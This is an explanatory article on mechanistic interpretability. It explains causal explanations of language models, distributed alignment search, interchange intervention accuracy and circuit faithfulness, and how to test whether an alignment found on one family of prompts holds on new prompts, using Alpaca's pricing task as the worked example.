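# Testing whether a causal explanation of a language model holds on new prompts

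## What a causal explanation claims, and about which inputs

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts how it continues. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every number inside it, but can't tell from the numbers alone how it arrives at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. One kind of account in this field is a causal explanation, which is a claim that the network computes its answer in the same way as a small, readable algorithm. Researchers test the claim by changing the network's internal activity partway through a run and checking whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. They usually do this on one family of prompts, often a single sentence pattern with different names or numbers filled in. An explanation that passes on those prompts may still fail on prompts of another form, so it needs further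 testing before anyone relies on it more widely.

### Activity, variables and swaps

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token position, and the numbers in these vectors are called activations. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per position in each layer. An 80-token prompt therefore produces about ten million activations, and an explanation has to identify the few that matter.

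In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) gave Alpaca a simple pricing task. Each prompt states a lower price, an upper price and an amount, and the model should answer Yes if the amount lies between the two prices and No otherwise. A *causal model* is a small algorithm, written as variables and rules, that is proposed as an explanation of how the network does the task. One causal model for this task has two true-or-false variables, "the amount is above the lower price" and "the amount is below the upper price", and answers Yes when both are true. Another finds the midpoint of the two prices and checks whether the amount's distance from it is at most half the difference between the prices. Both give the right answer to every prompt, so we can't choose between them from the network's answers alone.

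A claim about the inside of the network separates them. An *alignment* maps each variable of the causal model to the part of the network's activity that carries it. (The word does not refer here to the values of AI systems.) For example, an alignment might map the variable "the amount is above the lower bound" to certain directions in the vector at layer 10, token position 75.

The test of an alignment is the *interchange intervention*. Researchers run the network on one prompt, the *base*, while replacing part of its activity with the activity that another prompt, the *source*, produces. They make the matching change in the causal model, setting the variable to the value it has for the source, and then compare the two answers. The appendix of Wu and colleagues' paper contains an example, which looks like this when both comparisons are written out:

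| | Base | Source | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 2.50 to 7.50 | 3.50 to 8.50 | 2.50 to 7.50 |
| Amount | 1.50 | 9.50 | 1.50 |
| Above the lower bound? | False | True | True, from the source |
| Below the upper bound? | True | False | True |
| Answer | No | No | Yes |

The correct answer to both prompts is No, because 1.50 is below the lower bound and 9.50 is above the upper bound. If the swap changes only the lower-bound comparison, both variables in the base run are then true, and the answer should change to Yes. The pair is a good test because the answer would stay No if the swap did nothing or if it carried over the source's whole answer. One Yes is still weak evidence, since only two answers are possible, so researchers repeat the test over many pairs.

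One can translate the network's state into the variables of the causal model and intervene there, or intervene in the network and translate afterwards. The two routes must give the same result. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) treats this consistency condition as the basic rule behind the various definitions of causal abstraction, the relation between a detailed system and a simpler causal model of it. The strict definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) requires the two routes to agree for every input and every intervention. A causal explanation is therefore always a claim about some set of inputs, and whoever proposes it should say which set.

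### How researchers learn an alignment

The simplest alignment assigns a variable to particular neurons, which are single numbers in a vector. This often fails because networks spread one variable over many neurons and use one neuron for several variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this problem using a network with two hidden neurons. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output True only if both are 1. It adds the values of its two hidden neurons, subtracts 1.8 and outputs True if the result is positive. The obvious causal model has one variable for each input.

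On the input (0, 1) the hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94, and on (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. To test whether the first neuron carries the first input, we take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing −0.34 with 0.60 gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs False where the causal model predicts True. The alignment fails, even though the network does the task perfectly.

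This happens because the network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees before storing them, so the variable lies along a direction that doesn't match any single neuron. Rotating the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees gives the coordinates (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate now gives (1, 1). Rotating this forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to just over 1.8, and the network outputs True as predicted.

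In a real network nobody knows the angle beforehand. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it:

1. The researchers choose a layer, a token position and a number of directions. They run the network on a base and a source and record the vector at that place in each run.
2. They multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix, which expresses the same information in new coordinates.
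3. They copy the chosen coordinates of the source over those of the base and leave the other coordinates alone.
4. They rotate the result back and let the network finish its run on the base.
5. They compare the network's answer with the one the causal model predicts, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections that each reduce the error.

With *R* for the rotation, *h* for a recorded vector and *m* for a list with a 1 at every swapped coordinate and a 0 elsewhere, steps 2 to 4 amount to

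$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(m \circ R\,h_{\text{source}} + (1-m) \circ R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where the circle stands for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The network and the causal model stay fixed throughout, and only the rotation changes. DAS rests on an assumption that Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, spells out: each variable occupies a flat subspace of the activity, so that some rotation can isolate it. A variable that the network stores in a strongly curved way could escape the search.

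With DAS, researchers have to choose the number of directions by trying several values. Boundless DAS, an extension by Wu and colleagues, learns that number together with the rotation. It uses a soft mask that sharpens during training until each coordinate is either included or excluded.

For Alpaca, the rotation matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million adjustable entries. One possible objection is that a search over so many entries could create a match rather than find one that already exists in the model.

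### What the score averages over

Networks rarely satisfy the strict definition, so researchers report a share instead. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts. For a set *P* of pairs, each with a base *b* and a source *s*,

$$\text{IIA}(P) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's answer on } b \text{ after the swap from } s = \text{causal model's answer on } b \text{ after the same swap}\big]$$

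The bracket equals 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Researchers often repeat the search at many layers and token positions and put the scores in a table called the *IIA map*.

The set *P* matters as much as the rest of the formula. Wu and colleagues define the average over all possible inputs, which are too many to run. With their price format and limits on bracket width, the pricing template alone allows about 250 million prompts, or about 60 million billion pairs. Their held-out test set has 1,000 examples. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines IIA over a finite set of pairs, which is closer to what everyone does.

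Some pairs are uninformative because the causal model predicts the same output with or without the swap. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates IIA with an addition task in which one variable records whether the units digit carries a one. The base is 17 + 25, which carries, and the source is 30 + 47, which does not. After the swap, the causal model predicts 32 instead of 42. If the source had been 38 + 47, which also carries, the prediction would have stayed at 42, and a swap with no effect would have counted as a success. A worthless alignment would therefore score well on a test set full of such pairs. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can leave out the pairs that matter.

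The score also depends on the mix of prompts, even when every individual result stays the same. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to evaluate the expression "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. They then aligned the final answer with a location in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78. The alignment worked well on pairs of prompts where "A and B" had the same truth value, and badly on pairs where it differed. This is probably because the final answer equals C whenever "A and B" is false, so directions that encode only C can be mistaken for directions that encode the answer.

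The same alignment of the same network can then have a very different IIA depending on the sample. Suppose the directions carry only C. On pairs that agree about "A and B", the swap always gives the predicted answer. On pairs that disagree, it does so only when C is true in the source, which is half the time. If A, B and C are each true in half of the prompts, randomly drawn pairs yield an IIA of 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. If "A and B" is true in half of the prompts, the IIA is 0.75. If "A and B" is false in all of them, the IIA is a perfect 1.00.

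Even an explanation with a perfect score can misdescribe what a model stores. Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, an older language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second". But a second rotation inside the aligned directions split them almost completely into two parts that recorded which words had appeared (IIA of 0.97 to 0.98), so the directions held the two words and not the relation between them. The same attempt on a network that judges whether objects are equal stayed at about 0.5, which is chance level, so that network seems to store the relation itself. For BERT, both descriptions fit the tested word pairs, but they could well lead to different predictions for words of another kind.

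One response is to state in the explanation which inputs it covers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a procedure that divides the possible inputs among causal models, giving each model only those on which its IIA exceeds a chosen threshold. The remaining inputs go to a trivial model that explains nothing. This gives separate figures for how accurate the explanation is where it applies and how much of the input space it covers, which a single IIA value combines.

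### Circuits and faithfulness

An alignment concerns what a piece of activity carries, while other researchers look for the parts of the network that produce a behaviour. A transformer, the type of network behind these language models, consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which process the vector at each position separately. A *circuit* is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use the word for any sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They point out that the outcome depends on how one draws the network's graph, selects the connections and measures success.

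*Faithfulness* is the usual measure: how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the researchers disable everything else. The formula differs between papers. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that supplies the last name in sentences of one pattern: John and Mary go somewhere together, John then hands a drink to someone, and the right completion is Mary. The score *m* is the average gap between the log probabilities of the right name and the wrong one, and the paper defines faithfulness as a plain ratio:

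$$F_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{m(\text{circuit})}{m(\text{model})} = \frac{3.119}{3.484} = 0.895$$

Mueller and colleagues subtract a baseline first, namely the score that remains when every component is disabled:

$$F_{\text{baseline}} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond the disabled network, and 1 means that it matches the full model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula with the numerator and denominator each averaged over a dataset. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applies it to the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token.

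The two versions agree only when the baseline is zero or the circuit matches the model exactly. If the disabled GPT-2 had a score of 1.0 (an invented figure), the same circuit would score 0.895 on one version and 0.853 on the other. Unlike IIA, neither version is a share of cases, so both can exceed 1.

Researchers also have to choose how to disable a component. Many use mean ablation, which replaces the component's activity with its average over some dataset. Mueller and colleagues instead insert the activity from a contrasting prompt. Either way, a faithfulness score depends on both the prompts used to evaluate the circuit and the prompts that supply the replacement activity. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the score shifts when researchers ablate connections instead of whole components, falls when they ablate at every token position, and rises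 with the size of the dataset used to compute the averages. Researchers comparing a circuit's faithfulness on old and new prompts have to keep these ablation choices fixed, or the difference may come from how they measured it.

### Three questions about new prompts

Researchers find an alignment or a circuit on one set of prompts, the *discovery prompts*, and then score it on a different set, the *test prompts*. The two sets typically differ in *context*, which is everything in a prompt that the causal model treats as irrelevant, such as the wording, any added text, and the position of the numbers. If the network works as the causal model says, changing the context should make no difference.

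A poor score on test prompts can have several causes, and it helps to keep three questions apart.

| Question | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| Does the model still do the task on the new prompts? | Run it without any swap and count correct answers |
| Does the same alignment still work there? | Score the old alignment without changing it (a *transfer test*) |
| Does some other alignment work there? | Search again on the new prompts (*refitting*) |

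Task accuracy comes first because a low IIA means little if the model cannot answer the new prompts. Li et al. and Mueller et al. keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes do not count against the explanation. Wu et al. include prompts that the model gets wrong in their main results, so Alpaca's task accuracy of 85% was a rough upper limit on the IIA they could expect.

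A transfer test keeps the rotation, the chosen directions and the layer fixed. But if a new sentence comes before the instruction, token position 75 no longer holds the same word. Researchers have to decide in advance whether the alignment refers to a numbered position or to a role, such as the last token of the amount. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues allow alignments whose position is set by a rule. A transfer test can use a rule fixed beforehand, but choosing the best-scoring position after seeing the new results is a small refit.

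Refitting tests whether a new search can find an alignment on the new prompts, which is different from testing whether the original alignment still holds there. The two results can disagree in either direction. If the old alignment fails but a fresh search succeeds, the network may carry the same variable in other directions on the new prompts, or the search may have found a match that has little to do with the original explanation. Refitting can also suggest a difference in mechanism that a transfer test does not support. Makou and colleagues searched for circuits in five Pythia models on a copying task, using common tokens in some searches and rare ones in others. The 75 circuits they found differed in structure, which looks like evidence of different mechanisms, but the connections peculiar to one group of tokens generally worked for the other groups as well. Nainani and colleagues scored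 the unchanged circuit on altered prompts before they looked for new circuits, so they could report the two results separately.

Many papers also test the explanation on a held-out sample from the same template. Wu and colleagues trained their rotation on 20,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others generated in the same way. This helps detect a rotation that fits only its training examples, which is a real risk with 16.8 million adjustable entries. It does not show that the alignment works in a new context, because every held-out prompt has the same wording, layout and pair of answer words as the training prompts. For the task with John and Mary, the private test set in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark uses names and objects that do not occur in the public data, but vocabulary is only one part of the context.

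In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained an alignment for "the amount is above the lower bound" on prompts that all had the bracket 5.49 to 8.49. The aligned directions might carry that general comparison, or only the narrower "the amount is above 5.49". The two conditions are equivalent on every prompt with that bracket, so testing on new amounts cannot distinguish them, however many are sampled. They differ with the bracket 2.51 to 5.51, where an amount of 4.00 is above the lower bound but not above 5.49. Wu and colleagues froze the rotation and scored it on the second bracket, and the IIA did not fall.

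## Stating the claim and choosing the new prompts

The test with the second bracket changed only the numbers in the sentence. We can't tell from that result alone whether the alignment Wu and colleagues found would also work in a longer prompt, in German, or in a question about weights. Nobody can test every prompt, so researchers have to decide which prompts the explanation should cover and draw the test prompts from that range. They should decide this before the test, because if they set the range afterwards, they can leave out the prompts on which the explanation failed.

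### What the claim has to specify

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that the wording of interpretability claims often goes beyond the evidence. They sort claims into three levels, which they take from Judea Pearl's work on causality. For the pricing task, the levels look like this:

- Association: from the activity at layer 10, one can tell whether the amount is above the lower bound.
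- Intervention: swapping certain directions at layer 10 changes the answers, on average over the tested pairs.
- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt, the answer would have changed if those directions had held the other value.

Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher level. A language model working under human oversight compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods used to support them. In about half of the claims, readers could take the wording to imply a higher level than the method reached. This is a rough estimate, since the share ranged from 34% to 66% when seven models coded the same claims using the same instructions.

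A higher-level claim does not necessarily cover more prompts. As Joshi and colleagues point out, even a true counterfactual about one prompt does not extend to others without further assumptions about how the model works. Their checklist for authors therefore has separate entries for what the authors varied and where the result applies. The example entry limits a result to English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, and excludes other languages, larger models and other tasks. Describing the measurement and the prompts is safer than relying on a verb such as "encodes", because the paper's coding rules put that verb at the highest level and its checklist puts it at the lowest.

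Whether a claim holds for other models is a separate question from whether it holds on new prompts. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats each trained model as one observation from a larger population, which researchers seldom define. A mechanism could recur in another model in five respects: its function, its position in the network, the stage of training at which it appears, its relations to other components, and its geometry in the space of weights. Trott examined attention heads that attend to the preceding token in four sizes of the Pythia model, with nine training runs for each size. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in every size, but their layer varied from run to run. A claim that a mechanism is in layer 10 therefore probably holds only for the model in which researchers found it. Trott mentions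 prompts only in passing, as a possible further dimension, but the same reasoning applies to them. Test prompts are also a sample, and a score on them is hard to interpret unless researchers define the population they represent.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives this requirement a mathematical form. The claim is about an average,

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\big[Y(X,I)\big]$$

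where *X* is an input from a declared distribution 𝒟, *I* is an intervention from a declared distribution Π, and *Y* is a score between 0 and 1. For IIA, 𝒟 describes the base prompts, Π describes the sources and the place of the swap, and *Y* is 1 when the network's answer matches the prediction. A change to either distribution changes the claim. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a network for recognising handwritten digits had 512 units in a hidden layer, and a reduced version kept 256 of them. The two networks agreed in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of a swap, and in 69% when the chance was 50%. Neither figure is wrong, but anyone who quotes one of them without the swap rate leaves out part of the claim.

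A full statement for the pricing task could look like this. The allowance for added text and the pass mark are invented for the example.

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Alpaca, seven billion parameters |
| Variable | "The amount is above the lower bound" |
| Location | The learned directions at layer 10, token position 75, or the corresponding token if the prompt is longer |
| Base prompts | English pricing prompts with brackets 2.50 to 7.50 wide, amounts from 0.00 to 9.99, and up to 15 words of unrelated text before the instruction |
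| Source prompts | The same range, drawn independently of the base |
| Answer words | Yes and No |
| Counts against the claim | An IIA more than 0.05 below the IIA on the discovery prompts |

Wu and colleagues limited the bracket width because Alpaca made too many errors on other widths. Their explanation therefore does not cover a bracket such as 4.00 to 5.00, even though the causal model handles it as easily as any other.

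### What can vary in a prompt

The next step is to work out what the causal model predicts when each property of a prompt changes. The table starts from the instruction "Please say yes only if it costs between 2.51 and 5.51 dollars, otherwise no", followed by "4.00 dollars".

| What varies | Example | Prediction of the causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Values | "… between 3.10 and 8.40 dollars …" | Specified change: redo both comparisons with the new numbers |
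| Irrelevant text | "The library closes early today. Please say yes only if …" | No change |
| Position | "It costs 4.00 dollars. Please say yes only if that is between …" | No change in the answer, but the location may have to change |
| Syntax | "Say no unless it costs between 2.51 and 5.51 dollars, in which case say yes." | No change |
| Complexity | "… between 1.00 and 3.50 or between 6.00 and 9.00 dollars …" | None until researchers extend the causal model |
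| Subject matter | "… only if it weighs between 2.51 and 5.51 kilograms …" | No change |
| Answer words | "Please say True only if … otherwise False." | Specified change: True for Yes and False for No |
| Language | "Bitte sage nur dann Ja, wenn es zwischen 2.51 und 5.51 Dollar kostet, sonst Nein." | Same comparisons, with Ja for Yes and Nein for No |

Moving the amount to the front shows why the claim should state the algorithm separately from its location. At each token, a model like Alpaca can use only that token and the ones before it. If the amount comes first, the network processes it before receiving the bracket, so it can't yet have compared the two. An alignment tied to the last token of the amount will then fail, even if the network makes the same comparison a few tokens later. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses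 a variation that avoids this difficulty. Its prompts list eight objects in eight lettered boxes and end with a question about one box. The layout stays the same, while the queried object's position in the list varies from first to eighth. A causal model that looks up the box predicts the right object in every position.

Researchers should decide how complex the new prompts can be before they run the test. Rai and colleagues compare "10 + 50 =" with "10 + 30 + 20 =", which has the same answer. A causal model with variables for only two numbers and their sum makes no prediction about the longer prompt, so that prompt can't test it. Researchers could add a variable for the running total, but that would create a new causal model, which they should write down before they look at the results.

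Whether a piece of text is irrelevant also depends on the causal model. One of the prompts in the same paper adds a remark to the sentence about Mary and John, saying that Mary talks on the phone before John gives a drink to someone. The remark does not affect who receives the drink. But a model could complete such sentences by a simple rule, answering with the name that has occurred only once, and the remark makes that rule fail because both names now occur twice. GPT-2 small answers 98.8% of the plain sentences correctly and 68.4% of those with the remark. This drop could well mean that the model uses such a rule, in which case the remark was relevant. Rai and colleagues classify the remark as added complexity, which seems safer than calling it irrelevant.

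They also compare only prompts that differ in one respect, such as the order of the names or the voice of the verb, because if both changed, either could have caused a failure. A translation almost inevitably breaks this rule, because it changes the words, their order and their division into tokens at once. Researchers can avoid some of these changes. For example, German normally uses a decimal comma, as in 2,51, so they can keep the decimal point at first, or test the comma in English before translating. Once the explanation holds for each single change, combinations are worth testing too, since a claim about a broad range of prompts also covers prompts that differ in several ways.

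### Templates and generated prompts

Generating prompts from a template lets researchers compute the value of every variable and know exactly what differs between two prompts, but the prompts all share one wording. A language model can write more varied prompts, which someone then has to check.

Generated prompts can be near-duplicates of each other. For their test with irrelevant text, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for short random sentences and gave it two examples, one of them a headline about frogs. Of the twenty sentences they list, fifteen are whimsical statements about animals, and none contains a digit. The set is much less varied than a reader would expect from twenty random sentences. Because the task is about prices, text containing prices, dates or a second instruction would be a harder test. It helps to request specific kinds of text separately, remove sentences that follow the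 same pattern, and report results for each kind. Researchers who also use generated text to find the alignment should not split similar sentences between the discovery and test prompts.

A new prompt can also change the meaning by accident, even if it comes from a handwritten template. In Rai and colleagues' active example, John gives a drink to Mary, but in their passive example John "was given" a drink by Mary, although they describe the two prompts as having the same giver and recipient. The right completion is Mary both times, so checking the model's answers would not reveal the mistake. If a circuit works on one version and fails on the other, the cause could be the passive voice or the reversed roles. "A drink was given by John to" would have kept the roles the same.

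A reasonable compromise is to use a template for the part of each prompt that matters to the causal model and let a language model write only the surrounding text. The researchers can then still compute every prediction. They should also have someone read a sample of the finished prompts and write down the value of each variable without seeing the intended value. If the two values differ, the surrounding text has probably changed the prompt's meaning.

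### Keeping only correct answers

If researchers discard the prompts that the model answers wrongly, the remaining prompts may no longer represent the range in the claim. In the example of the sentences about Mary and John, suppose researchers keep a pair only if GPT-2 answers both base and source correctly. If errors are independent, they keep about 98% of the pairs of plain sentences and 47% of the pairs with the extra remark. The two sets could then have equal scores even though the explanation leaves about half of the second set unexplained. The share of discarded pairs therefore belongs next to the score.

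Filtering does not remove lucky answers either. Alpaca answers 85% of the prompts correctly. If all its errors came from guessing between Yes and No with even odds, it would be guessing on 30% of the prompts and getting half of those right. About 18% of the answers that pass the filter would then be lucky guesses.

The alternative is to score both groups. Wu and colleagues did this for the causal model with two comparisons, and their highest IIA was 0.88 on prompts that Alpaca answered correctly and 0.71 on 1,000 prompts that it answered wrongly. They take the second figure as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism in both groups, since it is far above the task accuracy of zero. But zero is too low a baseline, because a swap that does nothing can also yield the predicted answer. This happens when Alpaca wrongly answers No and the swap should turn the correct Yes into a No. Comparing the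 0.71 with the score of a random rotation on the same prompts would be a better test.

Selection can begin before anyone has written a test prompt. Wu and colleagues tried tasks in mathematics, logic and programming with several models of that time, and the models mostly could not do them. The pricing task was an exception. Choosing it made sense for developing a method, but the result gives no reason to expect equally tidy mechanisms in tasks that a model does less reliably.

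### Matching positions and pairing prompts

When added text shifts the token positions, researchers can do one of two things:

1. They can keep the length fixed by replacing text with other text that has the same number of tokens. Rai and colleagues build the pairs of prompts for their circuit searches in this way. It restricts the material: they ran their arithmetic experiments only on a Llama model, because the other two models split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens.
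2. They can define the location by its role and look up its position in each prompt. This allows text of any length, but the rule must pick out one token in every prompt, including those with a different word order.

A longer prefix also changes both the prompt's wording and the position of everything after the prefix. To separate these effects, researchers can first compare different prefixes of equal length and then vary the length.

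Researchers also have to decide whether to pair base and source prompts from the same context or from different ones, because the two kinds of pair test different things.

| Base | Source | What the pairing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Original wording | Nothing new; this is the score for comparison |
| New wording | New wording | Whether the same directions carry the variable in the new wording |
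| New wording | Original wording | Whether activity from the original wording has the right effect in the new one |
| Original wording | New wording | Whether activity from the new wording has the right effect in the original one |

An alignment can pass within each context and still fail across them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction encodes the variable "above the lower bound". In the original wording, its value is 1 for true and −1 for false, and the later layers treat anything above 0 as true. In the new wording, its value is 5 for true and 3 for false, and the dividing line is at 4. Swaps within either wording work. But activity from the original wording always counts as false in the new one, because 1 and −1 are both below 4, and activity from the new wording always counts as true in the original one, because 3 and 5 are both above 0. The direction is the same in both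 wordings, but the values that represent true and false differ. Testing only pairs from a single context would not reveal this, and averaging over both cross-context pairings would hide that the errors are opposite.

Pairing prompts from different contexts can also reveal that a swap carries more than the intended variable. Suppose both prompts have the bracket 2.51 to 5.51. The base prompt has the amount 1.00 and takes Yes or No as its answer, while the source prompt has the amount 4.00 and takes True or False. If the swap carries only the lower-bound comparison, the answer should change from No to Yes. If the network outputs True, the swap has carried over the answer word. If both prompts took True or False, the predicted answer would be True whether the swap carried the comparison or the answer word, so the pair could not distinguish the two.

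### Choosing pairs that separate rival explanations

The numbers in a pair matter as much as its wording. With the bracket still at 2.51 to 5.51, the aligned directions might carry either "above the lower bound" or the raw amount, from which later layers work out the answer. A pair with 3.00 as the base and 9.00 as the source can distinguish these two explanations because they predict different answers after a swap. Both amounts are above the lower bound, so swapping that comparison changes nothing and the predicted answer is Yes. Swapping the raw amount replaces 3.00 with 9.00, which is above the upper bound, so the predicted answer is No.

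With base 1.00 and source 4.00, both explanations predict Yes, so the pair can't help us choose between them. It does separate them from other rivals. The answer would stay No if the swap had no effect, or if the directions carried the narrower comparison "above 5.49", because neither amount is above 5.49. Researchers should list the rivals first, then check which pairs separate them. The next table lists four possible contents of the swapped directions and shows which pairs separate them. The base bracket is 2.51 to 5.51 in every row, and the source bracket is the same except in the last row.

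| Base amount | Source amount | Above the lower bound | Raw amount | The source's final answer | Nothing relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 9.00 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1.00 | 9.00 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 1.00 | 4.00, bracket 6.00 to 9.00 | No | Yes | No | No |

The pair 1.00 and 9.00 is the most useful for this claim, because only "above the lower bound" predicts Yes. However, a swap that pushes every answer towards Yes would also pass. The last row covers that case, since the claim predicts No there. It is also the only row where the raw amount and the source's final answer make different predictions, which they never do when both prompts have the same bracket.

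Many randomly sampled pairs don't distinguish "above the lower bound" from the raw amount. If both amounts are equally likely to be anything from 0.00 to 9.99, the two variables lead to different predictions in only 38% of pairs with this bracket. An alignment that carried the raw amount would therefore have an IIA of 0.62 when tested for "above the lower bound", but an IIA of 0 on pairs like 1.00 and 9.00. When researchers compare an old context with a new one, they should use the same pairs of numbers in both, so that a difference in IIA can't come from a different share of pairs where both variables give the same prediction.

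## Carrying a fixed alignment to new prompts

After choosing and pairing the test prompts, researchers can run the transfer test. Wu and colleagues did this for Alpaca in 2023 with several kinds of new prompt. Alpaca is weak by current standards, but the study illustrates well both the procedure and how a high score can be weaker evidence than it looks.

### The steps of the test

1. Learn the alignment on the discovery prompts and measure its IIA on other prompts of the same kind. This is the reference score.
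2. Save the rotation, the chosen directions, the layer and the rule that finds the token position. None of these may change afterwards.
3. Run the network on the test prompts without any swap and measure its task accuracy.
4. Run the swaps on the test prompts and compare each answer with the causal model's prediction.
5. Measure the baselines on the same test prompts, then compare the new score with the baselines and with the reference score.

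Searches that start from different random rotations can end in different alignments, so researchers usually run several. They should pick the best result in step 1, using only the discovery prompts.

Step 2 takes some care with Boundless DAS. The method learns where the variable's block of rotated coordinates starts and ends, and these boundaries are soft during training. Coordinate *k* takes only a share of its new value from the source and the rest from the base:

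$$\text{share}_k = \sigma\left(\frac{k-b_{\text{start}}}{\beta}\right)\cdot\sigma\left(\frac{b_{\text{end}}-k}{\beta}\right)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The temperature β sets how soft the boundaries are, and Wu and colleagues lowered it from 50 to 0.1 during training. A coordinate one place inside the starting boundary, and far from the other boundary, takes about half its value from the source at first and more than 99.99% at the end. For evaluation, they round each coordinate's share to 0 or 1. A transfer test should use this rounded version, because a soft mask blends the two prompts, which is a different intervention. In the alignments that worked, the block shrank to between 200 and 400 of the 4,096 coordinates.

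In step 3, the model may give different answers to the old and new prompts even if its accuracy is the same on both. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, report that irrelevant text around a task can change predictions on individual examples in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. Alpaca's accuracy falls from 85% to 84% when a short phrase precedes the instruction. In a set of 1,000 prompts, this drop could come from as few as 10 changed answers, or from 310 if all 150 wrong answers became right and 160 right answers became wrong. Researchers can count the changed answers by running each prompt with and without the phrase. If many answers change, they should score the swaps separately for those prompts, since the network may be working differently on them.

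The baselines in step 5 have to come from the test prompts because the same IIA can mean different things on different prompts. Suppose the network answers every prompt correctly, and both amounts in a pair are equally likely to be anything from 0.00 to 9.99. With the earlier example's first bracket, 5.49 to 8.49, a swap with no effect would give the answer predicted for "above the lower bound" in 59% of pairs. With the second, 2.51 to 5.51, it would do so in 74%. The second rate is higher because 45% of amounts are above that bracket's upper bound, compared with 15% for the first, and these amounts get a No whatever the value of the lower-bound variable. An alignment that had stopped working entirely could therefore seem to improve on the new bracket.

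As lower baselines, researchers can leave the network unchanged, swap the same number of directions under a random rotation, always guess the most common answer, or run the search at a location that can't contain the variable. Refitting the alignment on the new prompts gives an upper comparison. If the fixed alignment has an IIA of 0.70 on those prompts and the refitted one has 0.71, different directions would hardly have helped, but if the refitted one has 0.90, they would have helped a lot.

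Testing an alignment on twenty contexts probably takes less computing than finding it did, because scoring it takes only a few runs of the network per pair. Each of Wu and colleagues' alignments took about an hour and a half to find on one data-centre GPU, and all their experiments took about two weeks on sixteen of them.

### Four explanations of the pricing task

Wu and colleagues first compared four causal models on the original prompts. Two are the models described earlier, one with two comparisons and one that uses the midpoint of the bracket. The third has only one variable, "the amount is above the lower bound", and checks the upper bound in the final step. The fourth stores the whole bracket as one variable and compares the amount with it in the final step. All four give the right answer to every prompt.

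| Causal model | Aligned variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound only | Amount above the lower bound | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Both bounds | Both comparisons | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint | Midpoint of the bracket | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Whole bracket | The two prices together | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

Comparing the models with the baselines widens the gap between them. The first two models score 0.36 to 0.40 above a random rotation, while the last two score only 0.10 to 0.12 above it. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca compares the amount with each bound.

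The explanations in both rows can be true, because a network that makes both comparisons also makes the first one. The second describes more of what the network does, so the first row's higher score doesn't make it the better explanation. The score of 0.90 can exceed Alpaca's task accuracy because that accuracy is only a rough upper limit. A swap can put the network in a better state, so that it answers correctly where it would otherwise have made an error. Wu and colleagues point out that a causal model that also predicted Alpaca's errors could reach an IIA of 1.00.

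The case against the last two models is weaker than it looks in the table. Wu and colleagues searched at seven of the 32 layers, and at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. As a control, they added the token just before the amount, where Alpaca hasn't yet processed the amount and so can't have compared it with anything. But the midpoint and the bracket depend only on the two prices, which come earlier in the prompt. Alpaca could store either value there and look it up when it reaches the amount, and this search would probably miss it.

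### How the alignment did on changed prompts

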